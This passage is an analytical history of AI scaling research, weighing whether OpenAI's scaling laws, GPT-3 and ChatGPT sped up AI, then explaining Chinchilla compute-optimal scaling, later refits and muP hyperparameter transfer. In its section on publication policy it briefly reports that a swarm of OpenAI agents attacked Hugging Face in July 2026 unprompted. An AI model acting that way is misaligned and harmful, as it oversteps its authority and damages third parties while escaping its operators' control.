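The published law itself did little to speed up AI. Baidu's similar results in 2017 had not set off a race to build large models. Gwern knew the scaling papers and was more sympathetic to scaling than almost anyone, yet other companies' large models had made him think that the curves were starting to bend and that going past about 100 billion parameters would be hard to justify. He changed his mind when he saw GPT-3. Hiring also spread the idea, since Irving took the case for scaling to DeepMind about three months before OpenAI published its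 paper. Even Ellen, who objects that the paper drew competitors' attention to scaling, doesn't regard it as an infohazard, meaning information that is dangerous to spread.

OpenAI used the scaling law to help justify GPT-3, so most of the law's effect on timing came through that model, at least until other laboratories adopted the formulas for their own runs. Researchers can estimate how much compute the formulas saved those laboratories far more precisely than they can estimate what competitors would have done otherwise.

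GPT-3 clearly influenced researchers, but its effect on the people who controlled budgets was mixed. DeepMind's managers gave language models more resources, while executives at Google and Meta turned their researchers down. Hao describes GPT-3 as greatly accelerating an existing trend towards larger models, and the models announced in 2021 and 2022 fit that description. The evidence that GPT-3 sped up AI is stronger than the evidence that the published scaling law did, but most of it concerns the order of events, and some of those models might have appeared without GPT-3.

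In response to ChatGPT, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and merged its two AI laboratories, and Chinese companies and investors eagerly began to fund very large models. A Chinese researcher told Hao that before ChatGPT, no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for a technology with no stated use.

### How much did ChatGPT add?

The scaling team also bears some responsibility for ChatGPT, because OpenAI used RLHF to make it and members of the same group had developed that method. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his 2017 to 2020 work on RLHF against the argument that it did more harm than good. He accepted that RLHF research does not automatically help, and wrote that alignment research has to address real alignment problems.

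A critic in the comments estimated that ChatGPT alone, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, on top of whatever GPT-3 had caused. Christiano thought it reasonable to call the release "a really destructive decision" but would not count the whole sum as additional. He argued that ChatGPT had such an effect because people greatly underestimated language models, and that something was going to correct them, probably GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so by this reasoning ChatGPT brought the investment forward by less than four months.

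Christiano also estimated the effect of the $10 billion if it added to total investment. It would be 2% to 5% of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, and he guessed that an increase of that size would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He did not count other ways ChatGPT might have accelerated the field, such as drawing more people into it.

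These guesses are much smaller than Ellen's few years, mainly because Christiano was asking only what ChatGPT changed in a world that already had GPT-3 and would soon have GPT-4. Both models came out of the scaling programme that Ellen objects to, so GPT-4 can show that ChatGPT made little difference to the timing, but not that the programme made little difference.

### Early scaling and unused compute

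Some defenders accept that the scaling work brought large models forward and say this was a good thing. They argue that if nobody had trained large models while computer chips kept getting cheaper and better, the first company to try could have jumped through many sizes in a year or two, leaving little time to study each one. This unused computing power is called a hardware or compute overhang. GPT-3 exposed a small one. Gwern estimated in 2020 that a model with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million, well within the reach of large companies. On this argument, OpenAI's early scaling used up part of the overhang while the available jumps were still small, making later progress more gradual.

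Christiano says this was a common motivation at OpenAI in its early days, and in hindsight he believes the effect was real. He guessed that it did more good than all the additional safety work people would have done if AI had moved more slowly. When a reader asked about this, he explained that he had compared only those two effects. Faster progress also gave the safety community less time to grow, and he considered that harm larger than either effect.

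Ellen's main objection is that demand for chips creates supply. Microsoft built new data centres for OpenAI, and Nvidia increased production when its chips ran short, so the race used up the existing stock of computing power but helped create a larger one. When he put this to a commenter who defended early scaling, he admitted that he did not know how to model the effect soundly. The commenter, who offered no model either, conceded that AI chips are further along than they would have been without the boom, but still thought that having models earlier meant a slower final approach to powerful AI.

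The overhang argument holds only if early scaling gives the world more time with models that are capable enough to learn from. If early scaling simply made every later model arrive two years earlier, the period between today's models and more dangerous ones is no longer than it would have been, and society lost two years in which to pass laws and train safety researchers. It is hard to see how anyone could measure whether that period became longer.

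### Working at the frontier, and setting norms there

In a 2023 statement, Anthropic gave a different justification for building large models. It argued that some dangers may arise only in systems near human ability, and that some safety methods, such as debate, work only on large models. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them. Anthropic also argued that researchers need to see how safety methods change with scale, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone must have one to prove it. The company admitted that this creates a difficult trade-off, since safety-motivated research could hasten the deployment of dangerous technology.

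This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to the largest models, but a weaker one for building the largest model in the world, as the GPT-3 team did. In 2020 there was no comparable model to study, so the team could only get access by building one, but it could have waited for another company to do so if it wanted to avoid accelerating AI. Ellen also doubts that the access helped much. He argues that pressure from customers and regulators would have led companies to use RLHF or something like it anyway, to fix the relatively superficial problems it fixes. Anthropic counts RLHF as real safety research because later methods built on it, such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model partly on AI feedback guided by written principles.

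Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* tried to correct five beliefs he thought the company's critics held. A commenter complained that basically nobody held three of them, and that the post therefore seemed to engage with criticism while mostly missing it. Much of this dispute has gone the same way. It is easy to show that OpenAI did safety work, but critics like Ellen mostly argue about whether that work could make up for the acceleration.

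The remaining defence is that cautious developers at the front can change how the others behave. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies take much more interest in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, but there is at least one public example. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same, as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

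Around mid-2023, one forum commenter made what he described as a vague guess that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI three to five months closer over nine months, because each new feature pushed OpenAI to respond. Amodei accepts the general point, writing that a leading company has more influence on the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly, but believes its record vindicates the strategy.

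### Publication policy, and the case for slowing down

Anthropic's founders changed their approach to publishing after they left OpenAI. The company wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish capabilities research, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It counts work that makes language models more efficient as capabilities research. Under this rule, it would probably not have published the formula its founders published in 2020 for getting the lowest loss from a given compute budget.

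Anthropic also held back the first version of Claude. It trained the model in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began to deploy it only when the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. This seems to have been a real sacrifice, because ChatGPT took the market that autumn. But Anthropic did not keep to a general policy of staying behind. A month after the statement came out, journalists reported that Anthropic had told investors it planned to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. According to one forum commenter, some employees later said that the company had never explicitly committed to not advancing the frontier.

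If GPT-3 and ChatGPT influenced competitors more than the published formulas did, a rule about publishing papers doesn't cover what influenced them most. A company can keep its methods secret and still show that they work by selling the model. The rule also exempts mechanistic interpretability, which Anthropic classes as alignment science. Whether that exemption is safe depends on whether interpretability findings can improve training.

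By September 2026 Amodei wanted to slow AI development because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and the pace of progress, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he did not want any slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies. Sceptics suspected that the proposal was a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, and other critics said that pacing was nowhere near enough.

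Amodei still thinks that the calls for a pause in 2023 "made little sense". He argues that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models worth studying and believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The same reasoning would excuse the work of 2020, since researchers would have had little to study if GPT-3 had been delayed by a year. But it applies only to technical research. Governments, courts and universities also need time, and they could have used it before the models were worth studying.

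In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's rivals were further behind in 2020. DeepMind began training a larger model within six months but published nothing about it until December 2021, and most other companies took a year or more. The claim that somebody else would soon have done the same thing is therefore much more plausible for a result from 2026 than for GPT-3.

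## 2022: how to split a compute budget between model size and data

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, March 2022) concluded that the compute used to train Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, should have gone into a model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much text. DeepMind trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test.

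Twenty of the 22 authors had also worked on Gopher, so they were mostly correcting their own earlier work. Their reason was practical, because a developer usually knows in advance how many chips it has and for how long, and has the budget to train a very large model only once, so it has to work out the best size beforehand. The authors tested Chinchilla for bias and toxic language but claimed no safety purpose for the scaling analysis. DeepMind was improving its own training, which makes this research a useful comparison with the work OpenAI's safety team did two years earlier.

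### Three ways to find the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers, with about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the best way to split a given compute budget between model size and training data.

The envelope method used models of up to 10 billion parameters. The team trained each size four times, with planned run lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16, and plotted the loss of every run against the compute it had used so far. The lower edge of these curves shows the lowest loss any model reached on each budget. The researchers noted which model size had produced the edge at 1,500 points along it and fitted a power law. The best model size and the number of tokens both grew as *C*^0.50.

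For the fixed-budget method, they chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations and trained models of many sizes on each, giving larger models fewer tokens to keep the compute constant. A model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large is trained on too little text, so the loss plotted against model size forms a valley. They fitted a parabola to each valley and found that the best model size, at the lowest point, grew with the compute budget *C* as *C*^0.49. Researchers still use these valleys, called isoFLOP curves (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) applied them to models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it from left to right.

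The formula method fits a single equation to the final losses of all the runs:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β,

with *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *E* is the floor, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out of their formulas. The *A* term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the *B* term is the penalty for training on a limited number of tokens.

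The best allocation follows from this equation with a little calculus. Because *C* = 6*ND*, a model that is 1% larger gets about 1% fewer tokens. The larger size shrinks the *A* term by about α percent of itself, and the lost tokens raise the *B* term by about β percent of itself. At the best size these two changes cancel:

α × *A* / *N*^α = β × *B* / *D*^β.

Replacing *D* with *C* / 6*N* shows that the best model size grows as *C*^(β/(α+β)). If α and β were equal, size and tokens would both grow as the square root of compute. With the fitted values, size grows as *C*^0.46 and tokens as *C*^0.54.

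All three methods therefore imply that a developer should increase model size and training tokens in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times as many tokens. The DeepMind team repeated the fixed-budget method on two other datasets and got exponents for model size of 0.50 on a different collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code.

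By the envelope method, a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters on 205 billion. The rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, or *D* = 20*N*, comes from these estimates.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. The team chose 70 billion for Chinchilla, partly because a smaller model would have needed even more text. Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but half the width, which cuts the parameters to a quarter.

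| | Chinchilla | Gopher | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 280 billion | 175 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion | 300 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Training compute (6*ND*) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% | 43.9% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% | not given |
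| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 77.4% | 74.5% | 76.2% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge, 64 examples given | 72.3% | 61.3% | 71.2% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, one of which was college mathematics. Its average score also beat the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had predicted for the best model in June 2023. Its gains over GPT-3 were less consistent. GPT-3 used about half the compute but scored within about a point of Chinchilla on LAMBADA and TriviaQA.

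Some of Chinchilla's lead had nothing to do with the allocation. The team had also switched from Adam to AdamW, a variant that handles the gradual shrinking of parameters separately from the gradient, and had kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. This setup clearly outperformed the old one on a model with 680 million parameters. The team had only two large runs to compare, and they warned that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test passages.

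A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the split. The team trained two models with the same budget of 10²¹ operations, one with 4.74 billion parameters, close to what the 2020 formula recommends, and one with 2.80 billion, close to their own recommendation. Both had the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss. This is good evidence that the 2020 formula recommended models that were too big, though the experiment used less than a five-hundredth of Chinchilla's compute.

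### The mistake in the published formula

The three methods agreed less well than Hoffmann and colleagues suggested. For a model with 67 billion parameters, the envelope method gives 1.5 trillion training tokens, the fixed-budget method 1.7 trillion and the formula 4.1 trillion. They considered the results comparable and attributed the formula's smaller optimal models to the fit giving less weight to their small runs.

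In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found a different cause. They recovered the results of 245 runs from a chart in the DeepMind paper. Each dot's position gave the run's compute and model size, and its colour gave the loss. They dropped five runs with very little text per parameter and fitted the same equation to the rest.

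| | Published fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size penalty, *A* and α | 406.4 and 0.339 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| Data penalty, *B* and β | 410.7 and 0.285 | 2,085 and 0.366 |
| Growth of best model size | *C*^0.45 | *C*^0.51 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

Two mistakes explain the difference. DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller number made it stop before it reached the best values. The DeepMind researchers confirmed this. They had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded value in comments in the DeepMind paper's source file.

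The early stop also made the result look far too precise. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that describes how the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that measuring it that closely would take about 600,000 training runs.

The mistake did not affect Chinchilla, because DeepMind trained it at the 20 tokens per parameter that the other two methods supported. A developer who trusted the printed formula would have used about 3.5 times the best number of tokens per parameter, and so built a model roughly half the best size.

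### What GPT-3's budget could have bought

With *D* = 20*N*, training compute *C* is 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*², so the best number of parameters is the square root of *C*/120. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations. By this rule, the best model for that budget would have about 51 billion parameters and train on a little over one trillion tokens.

The refitted formula gives a loss for this allocation, for the one OpenAI chose, and for the one that the 2020 formula recommended.

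| Allocation of GPT-3's compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 formula | 300 billion | about 170 billion | 0.049 | 0.161 | 2.03 |
| OpenAI's choice | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.01 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 0.091 | 0.084 | 1.99 |

The formula describes DeepMind's text and vocabulary, so these are not GPT-3's real losses, but the rows can still be compared. At OpenAI's allocation, the shortage of data adds more than twice as much loss as the shortage of parameters, while under the 20-token rule the two add nearly equal amounts. Switching to the 20-token rule lowers the total loss by less than 1%, because most of it is the floor, which training cannot reduce. It lowers the part above the floor by about 8%.

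The small difference also shows that a model more than three times too big performs only slightly worse for the same compute, which makes the best size hard to locate. Besiroglu and colleagues found that for runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, the data are compatible with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### Why the 2020 answer was different

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the learning rate schedule had skewed Kaplan and colleagues' results. Training teams usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, so that the last steps make fine adjustments. OpenAI had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all its models, and had estimated the losses of shorter runs from measurements taken partway through. Those measurements came before the fine adjustments, so training on less text looked worse than it was. The DeepMind team also noted that most of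 OpenAI's models were very small.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the explanation about schedules with more than 900 training runs and found that it was mostly wrong. They started by copying the main features of the 2020 method, and got an exponent for model size close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before they corrected for their large batches. (The correction, which used the gradient noise scale, brought it down to 0.73.) Then they changed the method one step at a time. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages:

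| Method | Growth of best model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 method | *C*^0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | *C*^0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | *C*^0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | *C*^0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate | *C*^0.497 | 14 to 16 |

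The last layer of a transformer turns the model's final list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left out this layer's compute, along with the embedding table. This omits about 10% of the compute for a large model but about 90% for the smallest ones, so the smallest models seemed to use far less compute than they did.

Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. OpenAI had used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was often longer than the best run for a small model on a small compute budget. Such a model could finish warmup only by training on more tokens than it would otherwise have needed. Porian and colleagues gave each model a warmup of as many tokens as it had parameters.

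OpenAI's batches held about half a million tokens, so a small model on a small budget got only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues' last change was to tune the batch size and learning rate for each model size. They also had to make *v*, Adam's running average of squared gradients, cover more past steps, because gradients from smaller batches are noisier.

All three problems made the best model for a small compute budget look smaller than it really was, but barely affected the results for large budgets. This made the line on a logarithmic plot too steep, and Kaplan and colleagues then extended it to models hundreds of times larger than the ones they had trained.

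Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion without any large training runs. A model's embedding table grows in proportion to its width, while the rest of its parameters grow roughly with the cube of the width if depth increases in proportion. The total is then *N* + 47,491 × *N*^(1/3), where *N* excludes the embeddings. Embeddings make up about half of the total at 10 million parameters and less than 5% at a billion. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial loss curves for models of the sizes OpenAI had trained. They then ignored the embeddings, as OpenAI had, and fitted how the best model size grows with compute. They got an exponent of 0.74 with DeepMind's published constants and 0.78 with Epoch AI's, close to OpenAI's 0.73.

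They then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when counting embedding parameters and 0.74 when excluding them. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run's length barely changed the result, as Porian and colleagues also found.

The two groups differ on how much of the gap comes from how parameters were counted. Pearce and Song attribute most of it to the counting of embeddings, whereas in the runs by Porian and colleagues, counting, warmup and optimizer settings each account for roughly a third. The study by Porian and colleagues is larger and deserves more weight here because it varied the causes in real training runs, on models of up to 901 million parameters. However, its largest compute budget was about 1/20,000 of Chinchilla's, and the shares might change if the corrections were applied in a different order.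 Both groups agree that DeepMind's answer was correct.

### How well the rule has held up

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that some parameter counts in the DeepMind paper differ by as much as 15.2% from those implied by the models' listed widths and depths. They refitted the formula with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter in all of them. But when they added the same number of parameters to every model, the best ratio drifted as the budget grew. Adding those parameters has roughly the same effect as counting embeddings differently, so DeepMind's result could have been skewed by the same choice that misled OpenAI.

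*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the fixed-budget method. Some bias is to be expected, because the method fits a symmetric parabola, while the loss curves the formula predicts are asymmetric unless α and β are equal. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) raises the wider problem that, in the formula method, different sets of constants can fit the same runs about equally well.

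The Chinchilla formula's shape may be wrong as well. It adds separate penalties for limited size and limited data, so doubling the training text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In the Kaplan formula, that amount depends on the model's size. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted both formulas to runs near the best ratio of data to model size and used them to predict runs far from it. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, the Chinchilla formula scored 0.78 on average and the Kaplan formula 0.50. *Skaling* (2026) combines the Chinchilla exponents with the Kaplan formula's interaction between size and data, and in one set of runs its error in predicting larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's.

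These disputes matter to a team planning a very large run, but none of them supports a return to the 2020 advice. Google also found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion when it trained PaLM 2, according to Besiroglu and colleagues, and so did the Chinese company DeepSeek, though with fewer tokens per parameter for cleaner text. The rule's more important limit, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, is that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers who care about the cost of using a model often deliberately train a smaller one on more data than the rule recommends.

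### The same kind of finding without a safety motive

The 2020 advice probably wasted a good deal of compute. Pearce and Song say it did, and Porian and colleagues say the formula influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. But the amounts of training data suggest that developers imitated GPT-3 more than they used the formula. GPT-3, Gopher and Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model from AI21 Labs, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter model took 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. The formula recommends about 30% more tokens for that increase, but the developers trained it on 10% fewer tokens than GPT-3. For two years, GPT-3's example seems to have led other companies to build models that were too big.

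Chinchilla influenced other developers differently, through the paper alone, because DeepMind kept the model to itself. The model's documentation names DeepMind's researchers as the intended users and says the company will not release it. Porian and colleagues cite Meta's Llama models among the later work that did better by following DeepMind's allocation, and Besiroglu and colleagues say the findings shaped Google's Gemini models. The paper showed companies how to get a better model for the money they were already spending, so it didn't need to persuade them to spend more.

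DeepMind's work also bears on whether somebody else would have worked out the scaling laws if OpenAI's safety team had not. DeepMind, a commercial laboratory, measured the same relationships more accurately for business reasons, and published them in enough detail for outsiders to find its mistakes. But it started from OpenAI's 2020 paper, reusing its estimate of training compute and its question about the best model size. Geoffrey Irving, who had brought the case for scaling from OpenAI to DeepMind, commented on the draft. The work shows that a laboratory without a safety motive would improve on the 2020 results and publish the improvement, but it's weaker evidence that such a laboratory would have produced the original results by 2020.

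## 2022 to 2026: transferring hyperparameters from small models to large ones

The Chinchilla rule sets the size of a model and the amount of training text, but not the learning rate or other hyperparameters, which are too expensive to tune at full size. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), from Microsoft and OpenAI, tuned these settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The search took about 7% as much compute as training the large model. Their method relies on a set of rules called the maximal-update parameterization, or muP.

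### Settings that fail on a wider network

Some researchers used to tune hyperparameters separately for each model size, while others used the same settings for every size. Yang and colleagues tested the second practice by training an image classifier with two hidden layers at widths from 256 to 8,192. With the standard starting weights, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten over that range. The rate that suited the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest. Transformers trained with Adam on Wikipedia text showed the same problem.

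OpenAI had run into this problem with GPT-3 and used lower learning rates for larger models. But each model had a single learning rate for all its layers, and the layers of a wide network need different adjustments.

### How far one step moves the network

Take a network of width *n* with three layers of weights. The input layer turns the input into a list of *n* numbers, the hidden layer turns that list into another list of *n* numbers, and the output layer combines the second list into a single number. Real networks also apply a simple non-linear function between layers, but it doesn't affect the argument.

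Call the first list *x* and suppose its entries have a typical size of 1. The hidden layer has a table of weights *W*, and each entry of the second list is

*h*_i = *W*_i1 × *x*_1 + *W*_i2 × *x*_2 + … + *W*_in × *x*_n.

The weights start out random, so about half of these terms are positive and half are negative, and they mostly cancel. A sum of *n* such terms grows only as √*n*. So weights with a typical size of 1/√*n* keep *h*_i at about 1 at any width, and the standard starting weights already have this size.

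The changes that training makes to the weights do not cancel. The gradient for *W*_ij is *x*_j multiplied by a number that is the same for every *j*, namely how fast the loss rises with *h*_i. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight's change therefore has the sign that pushes *h*_i the same way as all the others do. The *n* pushes add up to

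change in *h*_i ≈ η × *n* × (average size of the *x*_j).

With a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes *h*_i by about 0.26 at width 256 and by about 8 at width 8,192. The second change is much larger than the original value of about 1. To keep the change the same at every width, the hidden layer's learning rate must be proportional to 1/*n*, so the wider network needs a rate 32 times smaller.

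The output layer also adds up *n* terms, so its learning rate needs the same factor of 1/*n*. Its starting weights have to shrink too. An update to the hidden layer moves each *h*_i in the direction that improves the output, which depends on the sign of its output weight. If the output weights start at the standard size of 1/√*n* and each *h*_i moves by about 1, the *n* contributions add up to √*n*, which is 16 at width 256 and about 90 at width 8,192. Output weights of size 1/*n* bring the total back to about 1. A wide network then starts with an output close to zero, which does no harm. Yang and colleagues recommend starting the output weights at exactly zero, because the best settings for small and large models then match more closely.

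The input layer needs no correction. In a language model, each token has its own list of *n* input weights, and each entry of *x* depends on just one of them, so a step of size η moves that entry by η at any width.

| Weights | Starting variance, standard | Starting variance, muP | Adam learning rate, standard | Adam learning rate, muP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | constant | constant | constant | constant |
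| Hidden | 1/*n* | 1/*n* | constant | 1/*n* |
| Output | 1/*n* | 1/*n*² | constant | 1/*n* |

muP also changes how transformers calculate attention. To decide how much one token should draw on another, an attention head multiplies two lists of *d* numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. Most transformers divide the sum by √*d*, which is right if the products mostly cancel. Training makes the two lists correlated, so the sum grows in proportion to *d*, and muP divides by *d* instead.

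These rules specify only how settings change with width, so a team picks a base width, such as 128, and uses ordinary settings there. At other widths, it multiplies each learning rate and starting variance by the factor in the table, where *n* is now the ratio of the new width to the base width.

Lowering the learning rate for the whole network is a poor substitute for muP, because a rate low enough for the hidden layers of a very wide transformer leaves its input weights almost unchanged throughout training. Yang and colleagues found that a transformer of width 8,192 reached a lower loss under muP than under the standard rules, even after they tuned the standard version's learning rate.

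The right factors also depend on the optimizer. Plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, needs a learning rate that grows as *n* for the input layer, stays constant for the hidden layers and shrinks as 1/*n* for the output layer. Google's T5 language models ranged from 220 million to 11 billion parameters but all used one set of hyperparameters. Yang and colleagues suggest that this was possible because of T5's optimizer, Adafactor, which scales each update to match the size of the weights. Hidden weights in a wide network therefore move by about 1/√*n*, which is closer to the ideal of 1/*n* than Adam's constant step. Later research on how far an update should move a whole weight matrix, instead of its individual entries, led to the Muon optimizer.

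### The infinite-width limit

Greg Yang and Edward Hu had worked out muP in 2020, in the fourth part of Yang's mathematical series *Tensor Programs*. They studied what happens to a network as its width grows to infinity. Under the standard parameterization, the network has no sensible limit, because its output after one training step grows without bound. The neural tangent parameterization does have a limit, but the network's internal activations barely move from their random starting values. Such a network can fit data but doesn't learn features, meaning useful internal representations of its input. Yang and Hu showed that muP is the only scheme of its kind in which every layer keeps learning features at infinite width.

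Settings transfer because of the limit: if networks of width 256 and 8,192 both approximate the same infinite network, then settings that are best for the infinite one should be nearly best for both. *Tensor Programs V* illustrates this with a simpler problem, in which the sum of *n* random numbers is multiplied by *c* and the goal is to find the *c* that gives the most useful result. The sum grows as √*n*, so the best *c* is different for every *n*. But if *c* is written as α/√*n*, the best α quickly approaches a constant as *n* grows, and a value found with a small *n* works for a large one. The rules in the table do the same for learning rates and starting weights. They have to be applied together, because if one setting is scaled wrongly, the others have to compensate for it.

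Yang and colleagues pointed out that this explanation leaves a puzzle. Transfer is useful only if the best settings settle at a small width while the loss keeps improving with width. If the loss stopped improving too, there would be no reason to train the large model. In their experiments, the best settings settled from a width of about 256 while the loss kept improving, but they could not say why.

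The 2022 paper describes itself as the "first major *practical* payoff" of the theory. The researchers were trying to understand when networks learn features, a question interpretability researchers also ask. They had not set out to tune GPT-3 when the series began in 2019, and they gave no safety reason for any of the work. muP is a closer precedent for interpretability than the scaling laws are, because within about a year and a half an account of what happens inside a network had become a list of settings to change.

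### Tuning GPT-3 on a small copy

The team first checked that a search on a small model could replace a search on a large one. For German-to-English translation, they used the same compute to try either 5 combinations of settings on a model with 40 million parameters or 64 on a copy a quarter as wide, and repeated each search 25 times. Searching on the narrow copy was much more reliable, and its typical result was slightly better, at 35.33 against 35.00 on a standard measure of translation quality. Copying the settings across without muP made training diverge, meaning the loss grew out of control.

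They then tuned both sizes of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, with a single search on a model of 13 million parameters. The search took about as much computation as training the larger BERT once. The larger BERT, which has 350 million parameters, reached a loss of 1.683 with the transferred settings, compared with 1.731 with settings that Nvidia's engineers had published.

The largest test used the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The team shrank its width from 4,096 to 256 and kept all 32 layers, which left about 40 million parameters. They tried 467 random combinations of six settings, including the learning rate, the scale of the starting weights and several multipliers. To save more compute, they trained 350 of these small models on 4 billion tokens and 117 on 16 billion, although the full model would train on 300 billion. The cost of the search relative to the full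 run was therefore

40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065,

which the paper rounds to 7%. The figure even counts the 101 runs that diverged as though they had finished. The same search on the full-size model would have cost about 11 times as much as the final training run.

| | 6.7 billion, muP settings | 6.7 billion, OpenAI's 2020 model | 6.7 billion, retrained with 2020 settings | 13 billion, OpenAI's 2020 model |
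|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.98 | not given | 2.03 | not given |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues, no examples given | 72.0% | 67.4% | 66.7% | 70.9% |
| LAMBADA, no examples given | 73.5% | 70.3% | 70.8% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, several examples given | 74.7% | 79.1% | 77.1% | 81.3% |
| TriviaQA, several examples given | 55.5% | 51.6% | 49.9% | 57.5% |

Overall, the new model did about as well on the tests as a 2020 model twice its size. This is strong evidence that a team can find good settings without tuning the large model, but weaker evidence about how much of the improvement came from muP, because the new model and the retrained baseline differed in other ways. The team meant both to use the same form of attention, but discovered after the experiments that the baseline used the older form. The new model's learning rate also fell along a straight line instead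 of a curve. Its training diverged repeatedly until the team switched to more precise arithmetic, and they could not afford to retrain the baseline that way.

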